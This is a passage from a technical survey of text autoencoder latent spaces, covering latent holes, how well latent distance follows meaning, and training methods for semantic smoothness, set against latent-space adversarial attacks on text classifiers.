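| Simplex method, explained below | 60.2% | 33.7 |

One reviewer complained that "the pizza is offered without toppings" and that it lacked flavor. The longest move in latent space turned the review into "the service is a great cut and the food is top notch in charlotte." The sentiment is now positive, but the text no longer mentions pizza.

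Xu and colleagues also used an algorithm that graphs which encoded samples are near each other. The samples formed one connected piece for a VAE trained on images and many separate pieces for a VAE trained on text.

This evidence concerns long moves in one chosen direction. The search by Zhao and colleagues typically changes each coordinate by only a few hundredths, while one standard deviation in a VAE's space can be close to 1. Vacant regions could therefore ruin long moves but have little effect on a short search around a sentence. A longer move would also change the text more even in a space with no gaps, so the parallel rise in the scores doesn't prove that vacancy is the cause.

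To avoid vacant regions, the team restricted part of the latent vector. They split the 80 coordinates into a group of 16 and a group of 64. For the group of 16, the encoder's mean has to be a weighted average of three learned vectors at right angles to each other:

μ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃, with every pᵢ at least 0 and p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1.

All such means lie in a triangle, the simplex, whose corners are e₁, e₂ and e₃, so moving to a corner can't lead outside the region that the encoder uses. Another loss spreads the training sentences through the triangle so that its interior and corners aren't left empty. Without this loss, only 12.3% of reviews changed sentiment. Without the loss that keeps the three vectors at right angles, the group of 16 suffered posterior collapse, and 10.8% of reviews changed sentiment.

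This remedy has limited use for adversarial search. Moving through the triangle changes properties such as sentiment, which an attack on a sentiment classifier has to preserve. The attack would do better to fix the 16 coordinates in that group and search the other 64, but Xu and colleagues left those 64 as they are in an ordinary VAE.

### A search for sudden jumps

Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, looked at what the decoder produces rather than where the encoder puts sentences. For two neighboring points on a path through the latent space, they calculate

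distance between the decoded outputs / distance between the latent vectors.

A point is in a hole if this ratio is unusually large. Li, Peng and Lin use the Wasserstein distance for the numerator. They credit the ratio to Falorsi and colleagues, whose test went from data to latent vectors rather than from latent vectors to outputs.

Checking a whole space in this way isn't feasible. With 32 coordinates and 50 points along each, a full grid would have 50³² points. Their algorithm therefore searches a small region in these steps:

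1. Encode the training sentences and use principal component analysis to find the three, four or eight directions in which the vectors vary most.
2. Choose a random cube in this smaller space that encloses a few encoded training sentences.
3. Pick a random point in the cube and draw a line through it in each direction.
4. Walk along each line in steps of 0.01 times the encoder's smallest standard deviation. Convert each point back to 32 coordinates, decode it and calculate the ratio.
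5. Mark a point as a hole if its ratio is above Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles.
6. Draw new lines through the marked points and repeat, starting again from a random point if there are none. Stop after 200 holes.

They applied this to five VAEs: a plain one with KL annealing, one with a lower weight on the KL term (β-VAE), one with cyclical annealing, one with batch normalization (BN-VAE) and one whose encoder doesn't have to output a Gaussian (iVAE). They trained each model separately on Yelp reviews, Yahoo text, SNLI sentences and Wikipedia sentences. For each of the 20 combinations, they ran the search 50 times and collected 10,000 holes.

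The holes were close together. In one run, the cube was about 0.1 wide in a space more than 5 wide, and the search found over 200 holes along 85 lines. More training data didn't seem to help. The Wikipedia set was more than ten times as large as the others, but in eight dimensions the search found 200 holes after about 100 lines in the plain VAE trained on it, and after 109 lines in the one trained on Yelp.

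Points one tiny step apart could decode to unrelated sentences. In one SNLI example, a hole in the latent space produced "a crowd smiles at people", while its neighbor produced "an old man plays with his dogs". Another hole produced "the bridge was an old gentleman", while its neighbor produced "a married couple is resting".

Models with denser holes also tended to write less fluent text. On each dataset, the Spearman correlation between a model's perplexity and the number of lines needed to find 200 holes was −0.70 or stronger. With only five models per dataset, a correlation of 0.70 or stronger in either direction would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The correlation had the same direction on all four datasets, which makes chance less likely, but the four results aren't fully independent because each dataset used the same five types of model.

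The rule for marking holes is also relative, so even a fairly smooth space can have some. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about 0.35% would exceed the limit, or two in every 600 points. Li, Peng and Lin show a line with several marked points among the first 100, more than a bell curve would predict. But greedy decoding creates a jump at every border between cells, and the test cannot distinguish a defect in the latent space from an ordinary border. Some of the holes may be places where a change in one early word changed the rest of the sentence.

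### Are the holes empty?

Li, Peng and Lin reject the idea that holes are vacant. They compared sentences decoded from holes with sentences from neighboring points and from the same positions in an untrained VAE. These are the average perplexities for the plain VAE, measured with the language model GPT:

| Training text | Holes | Neighboring points | Untrained VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 428 | 386 | 18,241 |
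| Yahoo | 872 | 831 | 18,736 |
| SNLI | 1,569 | 1,529 | 41,247 |
| Wikipedia | 2,443 | 2,357 | 5,377 |

Across all 20 combinations, perplexity was 1% to 15% higher in the holes than at neighboring points, and the difference was statistically significant in 18 of them. Perplexity in the holes was still far lower than in the untrained VAE. Li, Peng and Lin conclude that holes contain information from the training text.

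An untrained decoder is too easy a comparison because it produces random words, such as "inspect rioting shivering entrance". A trained decoder produces something like English from almost any vector, and even one whose output doesn't depend on the vector can still produce fluent sentences. Low perplexity in a hole therefore shows that the decoder has been trained, but not that the encoder maps sentences there or that the vector carries useful information about a sentence.

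The two teams also measure different things. Xu and colleagues call a region vacant if few encoded sentences reach it, while Li, Peng and Lin define a hole as a place where the output jumps. A border between two common sentences can therefore be a hole without being vacant, and a vacant region has no holes if the decoder produces the same sentence throughout it. Settling the question would require comparing q(z) at the holes and at their neighbors, which Li, Peng and Lin don't report.

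They offer a proof that their ratio finds every hole that Xu and colleagues' score finds, but the proof has two problems. The first is that it applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, which don't obey it. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

The proof also uses a different score from the one it is meant to cover. Xu and colleagues average the densities and then take the logarithm, whereas Li, Peng and Lin take the logarithm for each training sentence and then average. In both cases, a higher score means an emptier region. Suppose half the sentences lie at −3 and half at 3, each with a spread of 1, so 0 is in the gap between them. Leaving out a constant, Xu and colleagues' score is 4.5 at 0 and 0.7 at 3, so the gap correctly counts as emptier. Li, Peng and Lin's score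 is 4.5 at 0 and 9 at 3, so the gap counts as less empty.

### Matching the prior

Zhang and colleagues define a hole in a third way, as a mismatch between the aggregated posterior q(z) and the prior p(z). At any point where q(z) is positive, the density gap is log[q(z)/p(z)]. The average of this gap over vectors drawn from q(z) is the KL divergence between the two distributions. Their method penalizes this divergence instead of the usual KL term.

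Calculating q(z) exactly would require every training sentence at every step, so the method uses only the current batch, by default 32 texts. This limits how many texts the penalty encourages the model to tell apart. Even then, the model left many coordinates unused, so the team applied the penalty to each coordinate separately. These are some of their results for Yahoo text, with 32 coordinates and a test set of 10,000 texts:

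| Model | Information in z (nats, at most 9.2) | Active coordinates | Coordinates that match the prior | Log-likelihood using the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.0 | 0 | 32 | −330.7 |
| BN-VAE, mild setting | 5.9 | 32 | 32 | −327.6 |
| BN-VAE, stronger setting | 9.2 | 32 | 0 | −330.9 |
| β-VAE, KL weight 0.1 | 9.2 | 32 | 0 | −369.9 |
| Density-gap method | 9.1 | 32 | 32 | −358.0 |

The density-gap method is the only one of the five in which z carries nearly the maximum information while every coordinate still matches the prior. But matching each coordinate doesn't guarantee that the joint distribution matches. If two coordinates always had the same value, each could follow a perfect Gaussian, yet all the vectors would lie on a diagonal line, leaving the rest of the plane empty. The method also predicts test texts from the prior 27 nats worse than the plain VAE. Zhang and colleagues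 attribute this kind of drop to the decoder's greater dependence on the encoder, but remaining gaps in the joint distribution could also contribute.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that plain VAEs for text have no hole problem, while Li, Peng and Lin found thousands of holes in theirs. Different definitions of a hole partly explain this disagreement. A completely collapsed VAE matches the prior perfectly, but its output should also be the same everywhere, so there would be no real jumps to find. Both teams used KL annealing over ten passes through the data, and Zhang and colleagues' plain VAE collapsed on Yahoo text. Li, Peng and Lin don't report the KL of their models or how they chose each word. If their plain VAE also collapsed and they sampled words at random, some of its holes would be just sampling noise.

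A mismatch with the prior matters less when a search starts from a real sentence and stays close to it, because the search never samples from the prior. It matters more for attacks that decode random vectors, such as that of Ren and colleagues.

### Does the search tend to stop in holes?

No published study seems to have tested whether adversarial searches end up in latent holes. We might expect them to, because a search for the nearest adversary keeps only samples that change the target's output, and a jump to an unrelated sentence is more likely to change it than a small rewording is.

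Suppose 5% of the samples in a shell decode to unrelated sentences, and half of those change the classifier's output. The other 95% are close paraphrases, and 1% of those change it. Unrelated sentences would then make up about 72% of the adversaries. This share rises as the classifier gets better at handling paraphrases. If only 0.1% of the paraphrases changed the output, the share would be 96%.

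The published examples fit this pattern only loosely. Against the weakest classifier, the search changed "lost in the woods" to "lost at the woods", which could come from crossing a single border. Against the strongest, it changed "The man is walking his dog" to "A man is winning a race", which could be a jump or the last of many small changes as the search moved away from the original. Sentences from holes in the latent space are nearly as fluent as their neighbors, so a fluency check would probably miss them.

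Holes were measured in VAEs with 32 latent coordinates, while Zhao and colleagues searched an ARAE with 100, whose decoder received some training on noisy codes early on. Holes may be rarer in the ARAE. To find out, one could decode a few points very close to each adversary and calculate the ratio that Li, Peng and Lin use, then do the same for samples that were equally far from the original code but didn't change the classifier's output. If the adversaries had much higher ratios, the search would be favoring jumps in the decoded text.

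SPARTA may be less prone to this problem because it moves the center of its Gaussian towards areas where the average reward is high, and an isolated hole contributes little to an average over 32 samples. However, it also decodes the center after every round and later picks the most damaging valid sentence, so a single center that lands in a hole could still produce the final result.

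## How closely does latent distance follow semantic similarity?

Searching near a sentence's latent vector preserves the sentence's meaning only if nearby vectors decode to sentences with similar meanings. Latent distance usually reflects meaning to some extent, but it also reflects other features, such as length and opening words. It is least reliable for pairs of sentences that share almost all their words but differ in meaning.

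### Four kinds of test

In one test, people rate the similarity of many sentence pairs, often from 0 to 5, and researchers calculate how strongly the ratings correlate with latent distances. A high correlation may show only that unrelated sentences are far apart, but an adversarial search works among close pairs. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across pairs that range from identical to unrelated. If we keep only close pairs, whose distances vary a fifth as much, and the scatter around the trend stays the same, the correlation drops to about 0.38.

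Scores of this kind seem to be rare for text VAEs. Li, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *OPTIMUS*, tested their VAE on language modeling, guided generation and language understanding with few labeled examples. Good results on such tasks don't show that latent distance follows meaning, because a classifier trained on latent vectors can do well by relying on a few informative coordinates, even if other coordinates account for most of the distance between sentences.

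Another test is retrieval, in which researchers encode a collection of sentences that includes groups of paraphrases, then count how many of each sentence's nearest neighbors are its paraphrases. This tests short distances, but the result depends on the rest of the collection. Finding the paraphrases of a question about a spoon is easy if all the other questions are about cars, but would be harder if the collection also contained the same question about a fork.

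Both tests use only the encoder, but a search also depends on how the decoder handles vectors that don't come from any real sentence. Interpolating between two encoded sentences tests this. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) describes Bowman and colleagues' results as a progressive change from one sentence to the other. It adds that changing the vectors of ordinary autoencoders often produces malformed sentences. However, a strong decoder can produce fluent text from any vector, and the two encoded sentences are usually unrelated, so the steps between them are much longer than the steps in a search.

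The fourth test adds random noise to a sentence's vector, decodes the result and compares the decoded sentence with the original. It is the most similar of the four to the search by Zhao and colleagues, which also takes random steps, but the test averages over all the noisy samples, while the search keeps only those that change the target's output.

The rating and retrieval tests measure the distance between two encoded sentences, while a search measures how far it moved a vector. If a search moves a vector by 0.1 and decodes a new sentence, encoding that sentence might give a vector 0.3 from the original, because the decoder produces the same sentence from every vector in a cell. Good results on these tests therefore apply to a search only if it encodes each candidate again and measures the distance from the original vector to the new one.

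### What a VAE's vector stores

Bowman and colleagues hoped that the latent vector of a sentence VAE would represent properties of the whole sentence, such as style and topic, and leave the details to the decoder. Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, checked this by finding out which words the vector helps to predict. They compared the VAE's loss at each position in a text with that of an LSTM language model the same size as the VAE's decoder. A collapsed VAE would behave just like the language model, so any improvement must come from the latent vector. They calculated the relative improvement at position i as

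max(loss of language model − loss of VAE, 0) / loss of language model.

If the language model's loss on a word is 4 and the VAE's is 2, the improvement is 0.5.

Bosc and Vincent trained the VAEs with free bits, which let each vector carry 2 or 8 nats of information without a penalty. On 15-word texts from Yahoo, the improvement over the language model was concentrated at the beginning and end. With 8 free nats, the loss there was about 50% lower than the language model's. The improvement peaked in the same places on news articles, Amazon reviews and Yelp reviews.

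Storing the first word and the length is an efficient use of limited latent capacity. The first word is hard to predict without earlier words as context, so storing it reduces the loss a lot. Storing the length helps the decoder predict where the text ends. Bosc and Vincent point out that an encoder could even copy words into the vector one by one until it used up the free bits. The training objective would not penalize this, although the vector would contain no information about the text as a whole.

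They also compared the VAEs with idealized ones whose latent variable was the text's correct topic or sentiment label. The ordinary VAEs reproduced a text's first word two to five times as often as the idealized ones, and also recovered its length more often, though the difference was smaller.

A latent space that groups sentences by length and opening words is poorly suited to adversarial search. "The film is good" and "The film is bad" have the same length and the same first three words, so their vectors could be almost identical. "I enjoyed watching this" would be further from "The film is good", although both are praise. A search in this space would tend to change how a sentence begins, and the decoder would generate a new ending to match.

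A larger budget would let the latent vector encode more of the middle of the text, but Bosc and Vincent note that it also makes the model fit the data worse. The problem may be smaller in the ARAE and SONAR, which have no KL penalty. Optimus, the VAE of Li, Gao and colleagues, has one, and at its two lowest KL thresholds its vectors carried 3.5 and 4.7 units of information about SNLI sentences. If these units are nats, the vectors could distinguish only about 33 to 105 equally likely sentences, so many sentences with different meanings would have to share almost the same latent distribution.

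Other evidence suggests that latent vectors reflect how a sentence ends. *Recurrent Neural Network-Based Semantic Variational Autoencoder for Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2018) gives an example of two sentences with opposite meanings that both end in "enough lumbers". It argues that vectors from a recurrent encoder's final state hardly form a semantic space. The last words may influence that state most because the encoder reads them just before reaching it, while the training objective rewards storing the first words, and neither tendency favors meaning.

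*Spherical Latent Spaces for Stable Variational Autoencoders* (2018) tested whether a VAE's latent vector contains more information than a bag of words, a representation that ignores word order. One small network learned to predict the latent vector from the bag of words, and another learned the reverse. For a VAE whose vectors lie on a sphere, the predicted and actual latent vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.57. The second network was more accurate, so the latent vector held information that the bag of words lacked. But that information could be about which word comes first rather than what the sentence means.

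Bosc and Vincent found that encoders that ignore word order memorized less and captured topic and sentiment better. But such an encoder must give "The man is chasing the dog" and "The dog is chasing the man" the same vector, even though they describe different events.

### SONAR's length coordinate

Zinkovich and colleagues used 790 queries from ReasonSeg to measure how each coordinate of SONAR's latent space correlates with the number of tokens in the query. One coordinate had a correlation of −0.956, meaning that shorter queries tended to have higher values. A linear fit on that coordinate accounts for about 91% of the variation in length.

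Length isn't confined to this coordinate, although they describe it as "disentangled". Across 100 randomly chosen coordinates, the absolute correlation with length averaged 0.20, compared with about 0.03 expected for 790 queries if those coordinates were unrelated to length. Some of this correlation may come from content, because short queries that name an object differ from long questions in more than length.

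Latent vectors encode sentence length, which helps the decoder but can place a good paraphrase far from the original. "The cup" and "the object that someone would drink from" could identify the same thing in an image, but their vectors have to encode different lengths as well as different wording. SPARTA penalizes a change in length like any other movement in the latent space, so it favors paraphrases about as long as the original. Ignoring the length coordinate would only partly fix this, because the other coordinates also carry information about length.

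### Do paraphrases form clusters?

Each of the 790 queries had up to five paraphrases, and Zinkovich and colleagues used two metrics to test whether SONAR groups them together. The first, nearest-neighbor recall, takes the n nearest neighbors of a sentence with n paraphrases and calculates the share that are its paraphrases. If a sentence has four paraphrases and three of them are among its four nearest neighbors, its recall is 0.75. The metric averages this over all sentences.

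The second is the cluster-separation ratio:

average distance from a sentence to the center of its group / average distance between the centers of different groups.

A lower ratio means the groups are tighter or farther apart. If sentences are on average 0.2 from their group's center and the centers are 1 apart, the ratio is 0.2.

By these metrics, SONAR separated the groups about as well as CLIP's text encoder, which learned by matching captions to images. Zinkovich and colleagues chose CLIP because its space is known to be semantically well organized. SONAR's space is therefore similarly organized, and SONAR also has a working decoder, which CLIP lacks.

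Separation gradually worsened as the researchers included longer sentences. The growing number of sentences could explain some of this. The plots show sentences of up to 20, 25, 30 and 35 words, so each set contains the previous one and adds more. If the researchers calculated the metrics on these same sets, a sentence in a larger set would have more candidates for its nearest neighbors, which could lower recall even if SONAR encoded long sentences as well as short ones.

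Neither metric tests the hardest cases for a search. The other groups are paraphrases of different queries, not versions of the same query with a small change that alters its meaning, so a space could score well without separating "the cup on the left" from "the cup on the right". The separation ratio also averages over all pairs of groups, so two groups could overlap completely and barely affect it if the other 788 were far apart.

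### Which sentences break first?

Researchers at Meta ran a much larger noise test on SONAR while building a language model that predicts whole sentences as SONAR vectors. They scaled each sentence's vector x to put its coordinates on a common scale, mixed it with random Gaussian noise ε to get

√(1 − α) · x + √α · ε,

then reversed the scaling and decoded the result. They did this for 50 million pieces of text at nine noise levels, from α = 0.1 to α = 0.9. To measure what survived, they used word overlap (BLEU) and the cosine similarity calculated by an unrelated sentence encoder. They call a text "fragile" if its average score is low.

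Word overlap dropped faster than cosine similarity as the noise increased, which suggests the wording often changed before the general meaning did. But cosine similarity can miss a reversed meaning. With one encoder, the similarity between "so good" and "so bad" was 0.90, so some of the apparent paraphrases may have been errors.

Long texts were more fragile than short ones, especially those over 250 characters. The most fragile 5% were typically links, references, identification codes, numerical entries and texts that mixed languages. Short technical phrases also tended to be more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length. Without noise, SONAR reproduces links and numbers surprisingly well, and it reconstructs long sentences only slightly worse than short ones. A search could therefore start from a point that decodes accurately and still lose the text's content after moving away from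 it.

The result also depended on the decoder. The team trained a new English decoder on noisy vectors and left the encoder unchanged, so the vectors of the original sentences and the distances between them stayed the same. The new decoder's BLEU scores dropped much more slowly as noise increased. Without added noise, they were 86 to 88 on four collections of text, compared with 71 to 80 for the original decoder. So moving a vector a given distance can preserve the sentence with one decoder but not with another.

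Even the lowest noise level moved a vector by about a third of its typical length. Zhao and colleagues' average distance for their most accurate text classifier was only 2.6% of a typical vector's length, although they used a different model. The Meta test can identify which texts are fragile, but it doesn't show how often meaning survives the shorter steps of a search. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tests smaller noise, about 0.001 per coordinate, but on only one pair of sentences, which is too few to estimate how often the decoder makes a mistake.

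### Negations, numbers and swapped roles

Harder tests use sentences that share almost all their words but mean different things. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares each sentence with a negated version and with "fuzzed" versions, whose changes should affect the meaning less. If an encoder represents meaning, the negated sentence should score as less similar to the original than the fuzzed ones do. The GroNLP model showed this pattern, though the scores for negated and fuzzed sentences overlapped. With FastText, the negated sentences scored as more similar. For some models, the two sets of scores overlapped almost completely.

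The test also became less able to detect negations as sentences got longer. An encoder that simply counts words illustrates one possible reason. If a sentence has n words, all different, adding "not" produces a sentence whose cosine similarity to the original is √(n/(n + 1)), which is 0.91 for five words and 0.98 for 30. SONAR does more than count words, but it also averages over all the tokens in a sentence, so a single word could have less effect in a longer sentence.

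SONAR makes errors of this kind when it matches translations. Janeiro and colleagues report cases where it retrieved an English sentence with the wrong number, or confused "may" with "will" or "white" with "black". One error involved a Portuguese sentence about how many close contacts an infected person may infect in a year, where replacing "may" with "will" would turn a possibility into a prediction.

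Swapped roles seem to have had less testing. They are an especially clear problem for word counts, which can't detect them at all. The table below compares three sentences with "The man is chasing the dog." The word-count distances are exact, while the latent distances are invented to represent a better encoder:

| Sentence | Relation to the original | Word-count distance | Invented latent distance |
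|---|---|---|---|
| A guy is running after the dog. | paraphrase | 2.65 | 0.20 |
| The man is not chasing the dog. | negation | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| The dog is chasing the man. | swapped roles | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Distance based on word counts ranks the sentences in exactly the wrong order, so a search that minimized it would reach both sentences with changed meanings before the paraphrase.

The invented latent space puts the paraphrase and negation in the right order, but that may not be enough. Suppose another sentence in the same space has its paraphrase at 0.40 and its negation at 0.50. That order is also right, but no single distance limit works for both sentences. A limit of 0.22 excludes the second sentence's paraphrase, while a limit of 0.45 admits the first sentence's negation. SPARTA uses the same penalty weight for every query, so it needs distances to mean about the same thing throughout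 the space. Tests that only check the order of a sentence's neighbors, such as nearest-neighbor recall, don't measure this.

### What a high correlation leaves open

A search tries many candidates and keeps those that change the target's output, so it can find rare exceptions even in a space where distance usually follows meaning. Suppose people rate similarity from 0 to 5, the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, and their correlation with latent distance is −0.9, which is very strong. At any fixed distance, the ratings still vary with a standard deviation of

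1.5 · √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.65.

If the candidates at a certain short distance have an average rating of 4 and their ratings follow a bell curve, we can estimate the rating of the least similar one:

| Independent candidates | Typical rating of the least similar |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.4 |
| 3,200 | 1.7 |

Zhao and colleagues' search draws 100 samples per shell, and SPARTA can test 3,200 sentences for one query. Candidates decoded near the same vector aren't independent, so the real decline would probably be smaller than if they were. Still, the longer a search runs, the more likely it is to find a sentence that is close in latent space but different in meaning.

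Changes of meaning will be more common among the candidates that change an accurate classifier's output than among all candidates, even though the search doesn't deliberately choose the least similar one. The same is true of jumps at latent holes. A correlation averaged over all pairs doesn't measure how much more common these changes are among the candidates that change the output.

Researchers could directly measure how often the correct label changes by decoding random samples at the distances where a search usually stops and having people label all of them, including those that don't change the target classifier's output. If two in every 100 had a new correct label, a shell of 100 samples at that distance would contain two false adversaries on average, even if the classifier made no mistakes.

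## Can an autoencoder be trained so that nearby codes mean similar things?

Ordinary training does little to make an autoencoder assign nearby codes to sentences with similar meanings. Researchers have tried to encourage this by corrupting the input, adding noise to the codes or training on pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Corrupted input and noisy codes can make the latent space smoother, but only the sentence pairs provide information about meaning.

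### Four sentences and four codes

Shen and colleagues prove that an adversarial autoencoder can meet its training objective equally well with any assignment of sentences to codes. They make three assumptions:

- The encoder can map sentences to codes in any way at all.
- The decoder can learn any probabilities, as long as they change gradually with the code. For some constant L, |log p(x | c) − log p(x | c′)| ≤ L‖c − c′‖ for every sentence x and any two codes c and c′.
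- The codes of the training sentences look like samples from the prior. We can therefore treat them as a fixed set of points, and the encoder only determines which sentence gets which point.

If L is 10 and two codes are 0.1 apart, a sentence's probability can differ between them by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7.

Suppose the sentences are "The film is good", "The film is great", "A dog is barking" and "A dog is howling". The codes c₁ and c₂ are close together, and so are c₃ and c₄, but the two pairs are far apart. The sensible assignment puts the film sentences at c₁ and c₂ and the dog sentences at c₃ and c₄.

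Suppose we now swap the codes of "The film is great" and "A dog is barking". We can take the best decoder for the sensible assignment and swap the same two sentences in its output, so that each gets the probability the other had. The new decoder has exactly the same loss on the new assignment, and its probabilities still change just as gradually with the code, but a short step from c₁ to c₂ now changes the output from a film review to "A dog is barking". The same argument works for any assignment and any number of sentences.

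The proof treats sentences as unrelated symbols. Real networks use the same weights for all sentences, which may make it easier to give similar sentences similar codes. Shen and colleagues found that even an untrained recurrent encoder preserved neighborhoods well, and they suspect that training a plain autoencoder doesn't undo this initial bias. The theorem shows that the objective doesn't guarantee a sensible arrangement, but training may still produce one.

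In a small experiment, researchers took five random sequences of 50 zeros and ones and made 100 altered copies of each, flipping each digit with a probability of 0.2. An adversarial autoencoder with two-dimensional codes reconstructed all 500 copies perfectly but mixed the five groups together in its latent space.

### Reconstructing damaged sentences

The team addresses this with a denoising autoencoder, which has to reconstruct a sentence from a damaged copy. They make the copy by deleting each word at random with a fixed probability.

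The assignment of codes now affects the loss. Suppose the damage turns each of the four sentences into the other member of its pair half the time. When the encoder receives "The film is good", the original is equally likely to be "The film is good" or "The film is great". The decoder's best prediction gives each a probability of 1/2, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. This prediction is the same for both film sentences, so placing their codes close together helps the decoder.

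After the swap, "The film is good" is next to "A dog is barking". If the two codes are so close that the decoder must decode them the same way, the lowest loss comes from giving each of the four sentences a probability of 1/4. That loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, which is twice the loss before the swap, so the original assignment is better. Shen and colleagues prove this for cases where the codes within each pair are close enough together and the pairs are far enough apart, and they derive a related bound for larger groups.

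With this training, the autoencoder kept the five groups of artificial sequences apart. On Yelp reviews, with a deletion probability of 0.3, it recovered 1.5 to 2 times as many of each sentence's neighbors as the ordinary adversarial autoencoder did. For a review that called a waitress "fantastic, attentive and personable", the denoising model's five nearest neighbors all praised staff, while the ordinary model's included a complaint about a "bland and forgettable" sandwich.

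The denoising model also generated more fluent text than the other autoencoders at the same reconstruction accuracy. It succeeded 50.3% of the time in the tense test, compared with 17.2% for the ARAE. But a VAE with a low weight on its KL term reached 49.0%, so denoising is not the only way to get a similar result.

In another test, the team calculated the average difference between the codes of positive and negative reviews, then shifted other reviews by this amount or twice this amount:

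| Training | Shift | Sentiment changed | Word overlap with the original (BLEU) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1× | 7.2% | 86.0 | 33.7 |
| Ordinary | 2× | 57.5% | 27.4 | 139.8 |
| Denoising | 1× | 36.2% | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| Denoising | 2× | 91.8% | 7.3 | 61.8 |

At the larger shift, the denoising model's text is much more fluent than the other model's. But the denoising model changes sentiment more often at both shifts, which is useful for editing reviews and harmful for attacking a sentiment classifier. The shifts are calculated separately for each model and may differ in length, so the table doesn't show which model changes sentiment over a shorter distance.

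### Shared words and opposite meanings

Word deletion brings together sentences that share words, whether or not they share a meaning. With a deletion probability of 0.3, "The film is not good" loses only the word "not" about 7% of the time (0.3 × 0.7⁴). The encoder then receives "The film is good", and the decoder has to reconstruct the original sentence, which means the opposite. This training therefore favors putting a sentence and its negation close together. It doesn't do the same for "The film is good" and "I enjoyed watching it", which have similar meanings but no words in common.

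One of the team's examples fits this pattern. The smallest sentiment shift changed "i really love the authentic food and will come back again" only by inserting "never" before "come".

The neighbor test can't detect this problem because it also defines similarity by word edits. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the right definition depends on the task, and leave more sophisticated ways of damaging the input to future work. One option would be to give the encoder a paraphrase and have the decoder write the original. By the same argument as before, this would favor nearby codes for paraphrases. But if the paraphraser sometimes dropped a "not", training would again favor nearby codes for sentences with opposite meanings.

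### Adding noise to the codes

Training can add noise to a sentence's code instead of corrupting the sentence itself. A VAE does this for every sentence, so sentences occupy what Bowman and colleagues call "soft ellipsoidal regions" instead of isolated points. The decoder is trained to recover a sentence from anywhere in its region.

In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input produced very brittle codes. A tiny change could make the decoder write completely unrelated tokens, and the team found it practically impossible to train a good language model on these codes. They made three changes:

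- The autoencoder becomes a VAE with a small KL penalty and free bits.
- Training randomly drops 15% of the code's coordinates before decoding.
- Training also masks 15% of the input tokens.

The resulting autoencoder uses 128 coordinates for every four tokens and stays over 99.9% accurate even with noise of about 0.3 in each coordinate. A language model trained on its codes scored 4.70 on the team's quality measure, where higher is better, compared with 3.99 when the autoencoder was trained only on reconstruction.

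Noise of this size moves a code by about 3.4 in total (0.3 × √128), but typically by only about 0.3 in any one direction. If noise caused an error 0.1% of the time by pushing the code across a single flat border, that border would be about 0.93 from the code, and an adversarial search would have to move at least that far to change the text.

But a larger cell doesn't make the text in the next cell similar. The swapping argument still applies when every code gets the same kind of noise, because swapping two sentences in the decoder's output leaves the average loss unchanged. In the idealized setting, adding noise therefore doesn't favor codes that place paraphrases next to each other.

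A real decoder can behave differently. Shao and colleagues' decoder predicts its four tokens separately, so if noise makes two sequences impossible to tell apart, each token in which they differ adds ln 2 to the loss. The total is 0.69 for one differing token and 2.77 for four, so the loss is lower when sequences that share tokens are close together. But sequences that share most of their tokens can differ in meaning, as "is not very good" and "is now very good" do. If the decoder also received the previous tokens as input, the loss could be just 0.69 whether the sequences differed in one token or four, because the first differing token would identify the sequence.

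Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoder focuses more on reconstruction than on semantic structure. They suggest building one in which the distance between codes corresponds to similarity in meaning.

Other recent work makes codes more robust in similar ways. *Cosmos* (2025) disturbs the encoder's activations and hides some of the latent features during training. The VAE in *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) reconstructs text almost perfectly without noise, and its accuracy is about 0.92 at a moderate noise level. This accuracy measures how well the decoder recovers the original text, but a search also depends on what the decoder produces when it fails to do so.

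*How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) takes 100 random pairs of texts, decodes 101 evenly spaced points between the codes of each pair, and measures the perplexity of the decoded text. Training the encoder together with the model that generates its codes reduced the highest perplexity along the path to about a third. The decoded text is therefore more fluent, but the test doesn't measure whether its meaning changes gradually.

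### Training on meaning

Training needs information about meaning from outside the sentence itself. SONAR uses translations for this, and OmniSONAR also uses sentences that resemble a correct translation but differ in meaning. Paraphrases can be used in the same way as translations.

Entailment labels are a rougher guide to similarity, because the entailed sentence can leave out details. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is playing music", so pulling their codes together would place the first sentence closer to one that mentions neither the guitar nor the stage. Contradictions are useful as examples of sentences whose codes should be far apart.

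A contrastive loss combines the two kinds of example. Let s⁺ be the similarity between the codes of a sentence and its paraphrase, and let each s⁻ be the similarity between the sentence and one that means something else. A common version is

−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))],

where τ is a temperature. The loss falls as the paraphrase gets closer and the other sentences move away.

The choice of other sentences strongly affects what training can correct. Suppose τ is 0.05, the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.8 and the other sentences are unrelated, with similarities of 0.1. Even with 1,000 of them, the loss is below 0.001, so training has almost nothing left to correct. If the only other sentence is the negation, with a similarity of 0.85, the loss is about 1.31. The negation is closer than the paraphrase in both cases, but this raises the loss only when the negation is one of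 the other sentences.

An autoencoder can also get information about meaning from a pretrained model. *LlaMaVAE* (2023) combines the sentence encoder Sentence-T5 with the language model LLaMA. However, it continues to train the encoder, and the ordinary VAE objective doesn't require the encoder to keep its original arrangement of sentences. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) notes that most Transformer-based VAEs still use a Gaussian prior because it is mathematically convenient. The prior specifies how the codes should be distributed overall, but not which sentences should have nearby codes.

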